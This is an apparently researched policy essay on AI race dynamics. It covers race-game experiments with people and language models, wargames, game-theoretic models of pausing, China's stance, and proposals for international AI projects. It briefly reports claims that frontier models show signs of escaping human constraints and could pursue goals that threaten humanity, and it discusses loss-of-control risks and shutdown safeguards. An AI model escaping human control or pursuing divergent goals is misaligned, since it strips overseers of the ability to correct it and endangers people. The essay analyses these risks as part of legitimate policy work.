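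The volunteers came from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. About 44% of those in the analysis were from South Africa and 11% from Poland. A round of safe development earned 1 point if the opponent was also safe and 0.6 if not. A round of unsafe development earned 2.4 points if the opponent was safe and 2 if not. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level. A winner could then lose everything in a setback, with a probability equal to the maximum risk for that group (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option.

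These rules strongly reward a little cheating. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and two players who were safe in all nine would tie and get 59 points each. If one player were unsafe once and the other did not respond, the unsafe player would win the whole prize. Even in the group with a maximum risk of 90%, that player's risk of a setback would be only 10%, and their expected total would be about 99 points. This may help explain why people did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%.

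Players did respond to each other. When a player was level with their opponent and had just made a safe choice, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe one. Players who started with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading either finding as cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far.

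The pattern resembles the strategy that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm holds back until it sees its rival race. In Fernández Domingos and Han's small evolutionary model of their game, higher-earning strategies spread through a population. When the maximum risk was 90%, the most successful strategy was to start safely and then copy the opponent's last move. At 60%, it was to start unsafely and then copy, and at 10%, to be unsafe throughout. Hiding moves would disrupt both copying strategies, because a player can copy only what it can see.

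But the experiment did not vary what players could see. After every round, they learned their opponent's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. They had as much transparency and monitoring as the game could offer, and still often chose the unsafe option. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that visibility does not by itself prevent a race. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency and monitoring among the possible remedies for unsafe racing and among the extensions that future experiments should test. To measure how much visibility helps, researchers would need to run the same game with the opponent's moves hidden or delayed.

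### The same race with language models

In August 2026, a larger team that included Fernández Domingos and Han repeated the game with language models as the players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the people in the original data. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People also differed a great deal from one another, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

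The players also differed in how closely their choices tracked their opponents' moves. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model for each group to predict a player's next choice from the state of the race. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on whether it was ahead or behind. Deterrence requires opponents who respond and players who expect them to. Showing players more of what the other side does will change little if they pay little attention to it.

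Language models may not always understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a separate, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs 17% of the time. They did not give this full test to the seven models in the main comparison, so those models' choices may also rest on misunderstandings.

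The models were also easy to steer. Among those tested for this, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A language model's choices in such a game may therefore reflect the wording of its instructions more than the incentives of the race.

Pham and colleagues varied the level of risk, the instructions, the wording of the game and the number of players. All players saw the same public state before each move, so the effect of hidden moves remains as uncertain as before. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and apply them only to the models and settings they tested. The repeated experiment is thus a warning against using language models as substitutes for people in studies of racing.

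### Games with spies and broken agreements

Players hid things from each other in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about AI development. They act as governments and AI companies, including the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. An independent specialist questioned the three lead facilitators in a structured way about what they had seen.

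Players used cyberattacks widely, especially for spying, and the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Teams playing technology companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Players struggled to cooperate and usually did so only when governments imposed it, for instance by taking over companies or partnering with them. Even after agreeing to slow down and concentrate on safety, players had trouble trusting each other and often deceived each other.

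The games often ended with several teams reaching the most advanced AI at about the same time. In other games, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying it. The facilitators became more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They also concluded that good outcomes almost always required coordination between players with strong incentives to compete.

These games resemble the problem of hidden work more closely than the experiments do, because players could lie about their projects and spy on others. But what each side knew depended on what the players did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their conclusions on the facilitators' judgement of what kept recurring, not on a controlled comparison of games with more and less secrecy. We therefore can't tell whether agreements failed because players could hide their work or would have failed anyway.

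The exercise starts from conditions that resemble a race, and one of its purposes is to make participants aware of catastrophic risks, so the repeated races in it are weak evidence of how likely a race is in reality. The frequent deception under agreements may be more informative, although players who break a promise in a game have no real reputation or business at stake.

Spying could also change Fudenberg and Koh's results, since in their model a firm learns about hidden work only when its rival deploys it. A spy who reported secret progress earlier would shorten the monitoring lag and make pacing easier to sustain. But the players of Intelligence Rising also stole their rivals' technology, which neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models allows. A firm that expects theft has less to gain from racing in secret, because it may soon lose any lead. But it also has more reason to hide its work,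 so rivals without good spies would take longer to notice that it had broken an agreement.

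## Does calling AI development a race make it one?

Intelligence Rising put its players in a race by design, but real governments have to judge what kind of contest they are in, and they act on that judgement. Critics of race language fear that officials who keep talking about a race will create one.

People who say there is an AI race may mean different things. They may mean only that AI development is competitive, which it plainly is. Or they may make the stronger claim that its incentives are those of a race with one winner, where coming second is a disaster and nobody can safely stop. Critics add that calling it a race itself changes behaviour, for example by convincing a government that its rival will never hold back. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for the others. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, but that doesn't show whether China is trying to be first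 to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

### From a warning to an accusation

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talking about an AI race discourages the careful consultation that safety needs and could help start a real race. They distinguished the dangers of such talk, which arise even if nobody is seriously racing, from the dangers of a real race and of someone winning it. They did not measure the effects of race talk.

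In a later chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and agree that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were in such a race. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and gain from competitive policies. They think some people telling the story probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating. Such beliefs have been exaggerated before, as with the missile gap of the 1950s.

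The lobbying shows who benefits from calling AI development a race, but a self-interested claim can still be true. Rendall and colleagues also argue that the US government has not raced consistently, since it repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. That evidence weakened in November 2026, when the government tightened its chip restrictions.

### When is racing a state's best choice?

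Beliefs can turn a rivalry into a race by changing what each side expects to win or lose. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with a model in which two states each either race towards superintelligence or pause to make their system as safe as possible. The model assumes no catastrophe if a state that paused wins, and a 15% chance of one if a state that raced wins. They chose the 15% figure after reviewing surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale.

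A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely. W, the winner's advantage, plays the same part as enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. At W = 1 the winner takes everything. If there is a catastrophe, each state gets −C. In the older model a catastrophe was never worse than losing to a hated rival, but here it can be much worse.

Suppose that the two states are equally capable, that W = 1 and that luck plays a modest part (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation, which corresponds to a decisiveness of 10 in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues). If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. With C = 4, racing alone is therefore worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 4), or about 0.20. The same formula gives the other payoffs:

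| Cost of catastrophe, C | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

At C = 1 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both paused, but each gains by racing. At C = 4 they are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather pause if the other does and races only because it fears the other will race. The boundaries between the three cases are at about C = 1.6 and C = 8.9.

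Race language could matter most in the trust dilemma, where a state's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At C = 4, a state does better to pause if it thinks its rival is at least 31% likely to pause too. Suppose a year of speeches about an unstoppable race lowered its estimate from 40% to 20%. It would start racing even though the technology and the prize had not changed, and a rival that expected this would race too. The likelihood needed to justify pausing falls as the danger grows, from 79% at C = 2 to 3% at C = 8.

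Beliefs about the prize also shift the boundaries. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, restraint by both sides becomes stable at about C = 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling σ has nearly the same effect, because racing then adds less to the chance of winning. Officials raise their colleagues' estimate of W by saying that the winner takes everything, and their estimate of C by warning of extinction.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the safety institutes that governments set up after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. But much of this evidence concerns researchers and the public, whereas the model depends on what governments believe. The model also gives both states the same estimate of C, so, like Fudenberg and Koh's, it leaves out rivals who disagree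 about the danger.

A lead does not solve the problem either. If one state is ahead by 0.3, twice the speed advantage from racing, the leader does best to pause whether or not its rival races. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 18% by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so unless C is above about 3.9.

The word "moratorium" fits this model loosely, because someone still gets superintelligence when both states pause. The model therefore applies more to careful development than to a lasting ban, under which neither state would get it. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

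### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A month later, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that the beliefs behind such a project are reasons not to start it.

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that states understand this and act mainly to protect their own survival. But under those assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would expect to lose its deterrent, so it would have reason to attack the other side's data centres or chip factories before the project is finished.

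Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. The rival might not realize what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the buildings, electricity and supply chains it would need. Or the rival might hold off because it thinks it can win, but that would require a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

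If the assumptions are true, loss of control also becomes more dangerous, because a system able to defeat every army could defeat its owner's. It becomes more likely too, because a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement. Rivals would catch up with a system that improved gradually, or would intervene before it was finished. Rapid improvement would leave developers little time to find new methods of control, and the old ones might no longer work.

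If the system does obey, the few people who command it have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A project meant to save American democracy from a foreign dictatorship could therefore end that democracy. Davidson et al.'s *AI-Enabled Coups* describes this danger, which haste and secrecy would make worse.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected its rivals to. The dangers alone don't establish this, as one of their examples shows. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will build superintelligence. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese project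 below 10%.

They think inspections could achieve this, partly because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That distinction has since become doubtful. Frontier companies sell general-purpose models to the public and use them to help build more advanced ones, so an inspector may be unable to clearly distinguish a commercial product from a superintelligence project.

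The argument also applies only to people who hold both assumptions. A government may want a broad lead in chips and software without expecting one invention to end all rivalry. Katzke and Futerman accept that this was the dominant view in American politics when they wrote, and that it need not lead to a race to superintelligence.

### Would a race really lead to war?

The triple risk in the title of Rendall and colleagues' paper is that a country could lose the race, the race could cause a war, and humanity could lose control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack to stop a rival's project, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, doubt that an attack would work, or refuse to risk nuclear war over computer research that looks harmless. An attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.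 Leaders who are too sceptical about superintelligence to start a war over it may also fail to take precautions against losing control of it.

War could come in other ways. AI shortens the time leaders have to make decisions in a crisis, and a nuclear power that thought it was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two rivals could each expect to win a war against the other. A race would also increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

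Aschenbrenner makes the main argument on the other side, that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes America could reach superintelligence without a Chinese attack and would then want to use its lead for safety. They note that the Trump administration has announced a policy of "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the right goals. This is a good reason to doubt that the present administration would use a lead well, but a later one might have other priorities.

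Their own advice depends less on trust. They want the United States to do more safety research, even if it must act alone, and to share the results, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that protected its nuclear weapons against unauthorised launch. A government can share a safety method and continue to compete, provided the method does not also make the rival's AI more capable.

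### Is China racing for the same thing?

American officials say they want to win. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump says the United States leads China and will continue to. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of policies that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues on security grounds for a government role, and claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

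Chinese officials describe their aims differently. 陈 (2026), in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, an essay in *People's Daily*, quotes President Xi as saying that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. In September 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokesman responded to remarks by the leaders of the biggest AI companies by warning against fear-mongering and "vicious competition", according to Global Times' *GT Voice*. In *From digital to embodied intelligence*, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told Lin and Chen that China's strategy does not reflect "a mindset of rivalry".

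All three statements come from state or party media, and the two in *Global Times* are in English for foreign readers. A November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is more informative because it addresses a domestic audience. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from human expectations and might even threaten human survival. It also accuses unnamed countries of using security as an excuse for repeated export controls and exclusive clubs.

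*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (是说新语, 2026), a follow-up on the journal's website, advises countries to stop thinking of AI as a weapon and to build trust through less sensitive projects such as disaster relief and public health.

In the moratorium model's terms, the *Qiushi* article suggests that the party is at least willing to tell its own members that C is high. But a government that wanted its rival to slow down might say the same thing, whatever its own plans.

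China's actions are more competitive than its language. At his first formal meeting with ministers in 2026, Xi called for a "whole-of-nation" effort to remove the bottlenecks in Chinese technology, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*. The *People's Daily* essay that quotes Xi on cooperation also says that China will speed up breakthroughs in basic AI theory and core technology before 2030. Meta.mk's *Си ја гледа Кина како лидер на новиот глобален поредок*, a Macedonian news report, describes Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai as a challenge to American influence over AI rules. Xi also used the speech to ask for safeguards against loss of control. The report also says that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its best models, even as Xi promoted open ones.

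Much of this effort goes into using AI throughout the economy. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* reports that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers have adopted AI and describes chip self-reliance and the "AI Plus" programme as priorities. A China specialist interviewed on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* says that the United States concentrates on AGI and that China's approach is "quite different".

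Some Chinese companies do have superintelligence as a goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards it, with more than $53 billion in investment. The investment does not show what Alibaba is aiming for, since the same data centres can serve ordinary customers or train a much more powerful system. American spending is equally ambiguous.

Specialists still disagree. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, expects AI to be at the centre of the fiercest great-power rivalry in history, while Ó hÉigeartaigh considers the race to superintelligence largely an American invention. The public evidence is consistent with China competing hard over chips, industrial use and international rules without officially aiming to reach superintelligence first. It does not rule out a secret project to do so, since a government with one would have good reason to publish the same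 reassuring articles.

### The rivalry that would remain

The United States and China have real conflicts of interest, even if China is not racing to superintelligence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) uses race language when it warns that American economic and military dominance will "evaporate" if China gains a decisive advantage. But it also describes a conflict that would exist without the word "race". China has talent, political will and long-term investment, and the United States tries to deny it the best chips. Both countries' armed forces can use AI, and each country has reason to worry about falling behind the other in military AI.

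Chip policy depends partly on how close people think superintelligence is. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends the decision by arguing that AI progress had reached a plateau, so strict controls would mostly reduce American companies' sales. The advances of 2026 have made that premise outdated. Someone who thinks superintelligence is near has a stronger reason to restrict chips, and might do so without calling AI development a race.

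A government that gives up race language may still have a rival that keeps racing. In the moratorium model with C = 4, a state that pauses while its rival races gets −0.31, compared with −0.18 if it races too. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes a similar objection in a passage that Roussel and colleagues quote, saying that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Most critics of race language want joint restraint, so this objection does not defeat their proposals, but it does show why changing the words would not be enough.

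Competition has benefits too. Sales help to pay for safety research, and rivalry can spread power among more developers. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company competing with the American laboratories, released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, so people outside the leading American and Chinese companies can study it. There would be fewer such alternatives with only one developer. But wider access to a capability also gives more people the means to misuse it.

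Wanting to stay ahead does not have to mean abandoning safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race too little to decide it, and that it is uncertain whether they would help or hurt America. That may be true of testing and reporting rules, but it is harder to believe of a long pause in development.

### Can the effect of the language be measured?

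Each country's statements and policies supply arguments to the other. The American Enterprise Institute cited Alibaba's roadmap as a reason for the United States not to pause. Meta.mk reports that Chinese state media increasingly present Beijing's strategy as a response to an American attempt to build an "AI iron curtain". American opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, warn that new rules would let competitors catch up.

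These examples fit the claim that race language is self-reinforcing, but they do not prove it. Alibaba announced an investment as well as a goal, and the Chinese government is responding to export controls as well as speeches. American officials who dislike regulation might have opposed it anyway and found the race a convenient argument. Rendall and colleagues do not separate the effect of the words from the effect of the accompanying policies, and neither do Roussel and colleagues or Katzke and Futerman, whose papers concern incentives.

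An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same game with the same payoffs and telling only one group that it was in a race. If that group took more risks, researchers could ask whether its members valued winning more or expected less restraint from their opponents. The race experiments by Pham and colleagues showed that changing the instructions can sharply alter language models' choices, but this is little evidence of how the officials who decide AI policy would respond. Those officials also have intelligence reports, military advice and years of dealings with their rival, so even a strong effect on volunteers might be much weaker on them.

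## What would it mean to develop advanced AI as shared infrastructure?

Most critics of race language want rivals to hold back together while each continues to build its own AI. Some researchers go further and want several countries to build the most advanced AI in a single project. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states share the cost of its particle accelerators. The label covers quite different plans, from ones the United States would run to ones that aim to catch up with it.

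### Five proposals

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage proposes a civilian project that would start with a few companies and countries and, he hopes, eventually include every country. Members would first develop chips and data centres that even the most capable states could not break into. They would then agree on how to keep AI safe as it improves, and only after that pool their computing power and methods to build systems well beyond human level. Finally, they would distribute the benefits worldwide. Brundage puts security first because reckless developers would probably steal whatever a poorly protected project built.

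*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, had already called for such a laboratory in broad terms. EU countries would found it with close partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Its programme directors would have wide freedom to run projects lasting five to seven years.

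*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also proposes a partnership without the United States and China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries that have strengths in AI but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. These countries can now either rely on American or Chinese models, whose suppliers could cut off access or collect the countries' data, or avoid those models and fall behind.

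The other two plans put the United States in charge. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies. He thinks CERN is a poor comparison, because particle physics has little military use and AI has a lot. His preferred model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and their level of access depends on what they contribute. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

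The research organisation Forethought models its proposal for an international AGI project on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presented the idea without claiming that a joint project was desirable. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours one and proposes members, voting shares and a draft treaty, but warns that many of the details are probably wrong. The founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. These countries either already share intelligence or supply essential parts of the chip industry.

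### Who would own the project and make the decisions?

Brundage leaves the legal form open. He thinks countries can gather AI development in one place without giving a few people control over it, as long as more dangerous decisions need approval from more people. Under ordinary voting, a member with its own secret AI project could vote for delays while it caught up, so he suggests letting randomly chosen citizens make some of the decisions.

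The European laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, an existing legal form for research partnerships between the EU and companies. Representatives of the member countries would sit on its board. Their votes would be weighted partly by each country's investment, and major decisions would need more than a simple majority. The board would appoint the director and approve important releases but stay out of daily management. Companies could advise but not vote. Petropoulos and colleagues also want two independent expert boards, since politicians would otherwise have to rely on the laboratory's own staff for technical advice.

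Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Other countries and companies could buy 23%, and the last 10% would go to all countries that follow the project's rules, even if they do not join. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to train into the AI or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

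That second condition matters because companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would have at least 68% of the remaining votes, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself, but it would still need five of the other eight founders to agree. The arrangement would be provisional, and members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

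Belfield expects less power-sharing. He thinks the US government would reject any voting system in which it could be outvoted or deadlocked, so it would consult its partners and then make the decision itself. The partners could influence it mainly by threatening to leave. Abecassis and colleagues leave voting rules to the founding members and ask only for quick decisions under the oversight of member states.

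### How much would it cost?

Abecassis and colleagues projected the cost of staying at the frontier by extending past trends from xAI's spending on its Grok models:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

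The figures for training runs leave out staff costs, and a leading developer may need several large runs a year. Abecassis and colleagues also warn that the method is unreliable. If their growth rate continued, a leading run would cost about $38 billion in 2030. Belfield estimates $10 billion to $100 billion for around that date, while Forethought expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A group of middle-sized countries could plausibly afford the lowest of these sums, but almost no one except the United States could afford the highest.

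The European plan would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. That could buy a cluster of the size projected for 2028, but the project would struggle to keep up afterwards. AI chips last about four years, during which the price of a leading cluster would rise 13-fold at the projected growth rate. Petropoulos and colleagues accept that the initial sum could not sustain the laboratory. They want long-term commitments from members, along with income from licensing models and renting out spare computing power.

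Private spending is far larger. Abecassis and colleagues put American companies' expected investment in AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion in 2025. The European laboratory's annual budget would be roughly 4% of that, and private investment has risen since. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, while a research laboratory could use most of its own for research.

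Both plans that exclude the United States therefore depend on making better use of less money. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the frontier at lower cost, and suggest working on new methods instead of matching the largest companies' scale. Open-weight models lag the frontier by only a short time, which suggests that a smaller project could get close. This is weaker evidence that one could take the lead, because some developers of open-weight models may have learned from the leaders' models.

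Forethought, by contrast, wants its project to get decisively ahead by paying for training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise take place. If a run cost $1 trillion and founders paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would owe at least $520 billion and the other eight founders together at least $150 billion.

Brundage suggests how contributions could begin, though he gives no total. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. Members could also sign commitments that bind them only once enough others have signed. Small steps and conditional promises would reduce the risk of going first. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, that risk helps keep firms racing.

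### Who could use the models, and who would hold the weights?

None of these plans would make every model available to everyone. The European laboratory would release its early models with open weights. When models became too dangerous for that, it would license the weights to vetted companies, which would pay for research in return. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models to itself and run those models for customers. Brundage similarly suggests giving people around the world limited remote access to the best system and freer access to weaker versions, some of which they might be able to download.

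Abecassis and colleagues leave the choice between licensing, central access and open release to the founders, but they want companies in member countries to have cheap, guaranteed access. In Belfield's plan, partners could either use a model that the project hosts or receive the weights for approved organisations to run domestically. The United States would have the best access under either option.

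Belfield would keep the computing clusters in the United States and have its security services protect them. This would help against theft by outsiders, but it would not protect allies if the United States decided to keep the AI for itself. Forethought tries to prevent that by placing half of the data centres outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that can shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

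Forethought is not sure that this is technically possible. Encryption protects a stored model, but a computer normally has to decrypt the model to run it. Some chips have protected areas for running decrypted models, but Brundage noted that a full-size frontier model would not fit in them. Until chipmakers solve this, a country that houses a running model may be able to copy it. Belfield also warns that a cluster spread across countries would be slower, more expensive and harder to secure than one in a single place.

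Brundage also worries about people leaking methods. He would test whether the project could divide its research secrets among teams so that no single defector could reveal them all. He admits that dividing the secrets too much could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. To prevent that, he wants strong whistleblower protection and a clear public record of who can change the AI's goals.

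The European plan has two levels of security. Universities and companies could work on less sensitive research, while the laboratory's staff would do the rest in-house. Partial members would see only the less sensitive work. Abecassis and colleagues say little about protecting model weights. They are more concerned about data centres owned by foreign companies, which could cut off access or interfere with a model.

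### What would happen to everyone else's AI?

A joint project can end a race only if the other racers join it, stop or fall far behind. The two plans without the United States are not designed to do this. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would carry on as before, and the new project would compete with them. Its members would gain mainly by sharing costs and depending less on foreign suppliers.

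Abecassis and colleagues hope that such a competitor would nevertheless encourage responsible development, because good researchers would want to work there and other developers would have to improve to keep them. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But this figure includes foreigners who now work for American companies, who might have a reason to go home but wouldn't necessarily do so.

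Belfield's partnership would gradually absorb its competitors. It would begin with a pilot project. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Other developers could buy the chips once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. They could still build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models, so governments would not have to ban private frontier training. China would remain outside, and export controls would continue to limit its access to chips.

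Forethought proposes that members ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to AI, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and some of the reserved shares. Non-members that kept training them would lose all AI-related trade with members.

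Brundage would leave smaller developers alone and use intelligence services to watch for frontier projects outside the collaboration. He leaves open whether such projects would be legal, because that would depend on what governments had agreed by then. Unlike Belfield, he thinks China should join fairly early, because it is strong in AI and because so much of the chip industry is in Taiwan.

### Would a joint project remove the reason to race?

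Brundage, Belfield and Forethought all rely on the idea that if the leading developers merge, they no longer have to worry about each other, and the combined project may be far enough ahead of everyone else to slow down when it needs to. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a wider gap between the leader and its rivals likewise lets the leader be more careful.

The gap that matters, though, is between the project and the best developer still outside it. If every American company joined and no Chinese company did, that gap might be only months at first. The project would have to widen it by combining its members' computing power and methods. Brundage and Forethought both accept that this would probably speed up advances in AI capabilities, at least for a time, but they think the ability to stop later justifies it.

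Sharing the benefits could also give outsiders less reason to race. A participant in an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argued that countries inside a joint project would have less reason to develop frontier AI themselves. This corresponds to lower enmity in the race models, since a country loses less when someone else's project succeeds.

Forethought extends the idea to non-members but offers them only small shares. It would divide half of the reserved 10% equally among countries and half by population. If all the world's countries qualified, China would get about 0.9% of the project, compared with 52% for the United States. China could buy a larger share by joining, but a Chinese government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would probably care more about control than about dividends. Losing AI-related trade might influence it more,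 though the loss would matter less if China could make its own chips.

Forethought mentions lower costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips as reasons the United States might share AI development even though it already leads. Allies could also threaten to withhold the machines needed to make advanced chips, some of which only the Dutch company ASML produces. Belfield agrees that this gives them some leverage, but doubts they would use it fully because allies in East Asia depend on the United States for their defence.

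Belfield gives another reason to include allies. A rival might fear that an American president could secretly order a surprise attack using advanced AI. It would have less to fear from a joint project, because a president would find it hard to persuade several governments and companies to take part without the plan leaking. This argument is more convincing if the partners have real control. In Belfield's plan they are only consulted, so their main safeguard is that they would know what was going on.

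Belfield compares an allied project with a private one and one run by the US government alone. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and avoiding misuse, but second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

### How public AI differs

Governments can also share AI without jointly trying to lead the field. In public AI, a public body provides computing power or models as a service, much as a public library provides books. Researchers and small companies use the service for their own purposes. Konwinski's proposed research commons would be an example.

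Public computing of this kind already exists. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which Belfield lists among allied countries' public computing projects, cost £585 million. Germany's Jupiter has 24,000 graphics processors. The EU's AI Factories programme uses public supercomputers to support start-ups and academic research. Petropoulos and colleagues think the programme is useful but that its resources are too small and scattered for frontier development. The programme also has no central research plan.

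Public AI can spread the technology's benefits and let more people examine how models work. It does little to change the incentives of the leading companies, which would still face the same competitors. It may also conflict with the joint projects, because Abecassis and colleagues want to train frontier models on some of the same European machines. Start-ups and universities cannot use a machine while it is training a frontier model.

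### What exists in December 2026?

Nobody has set up any of the five proposed projects. The nearest equivalent, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), has initial funding commitments but is not yet operating.

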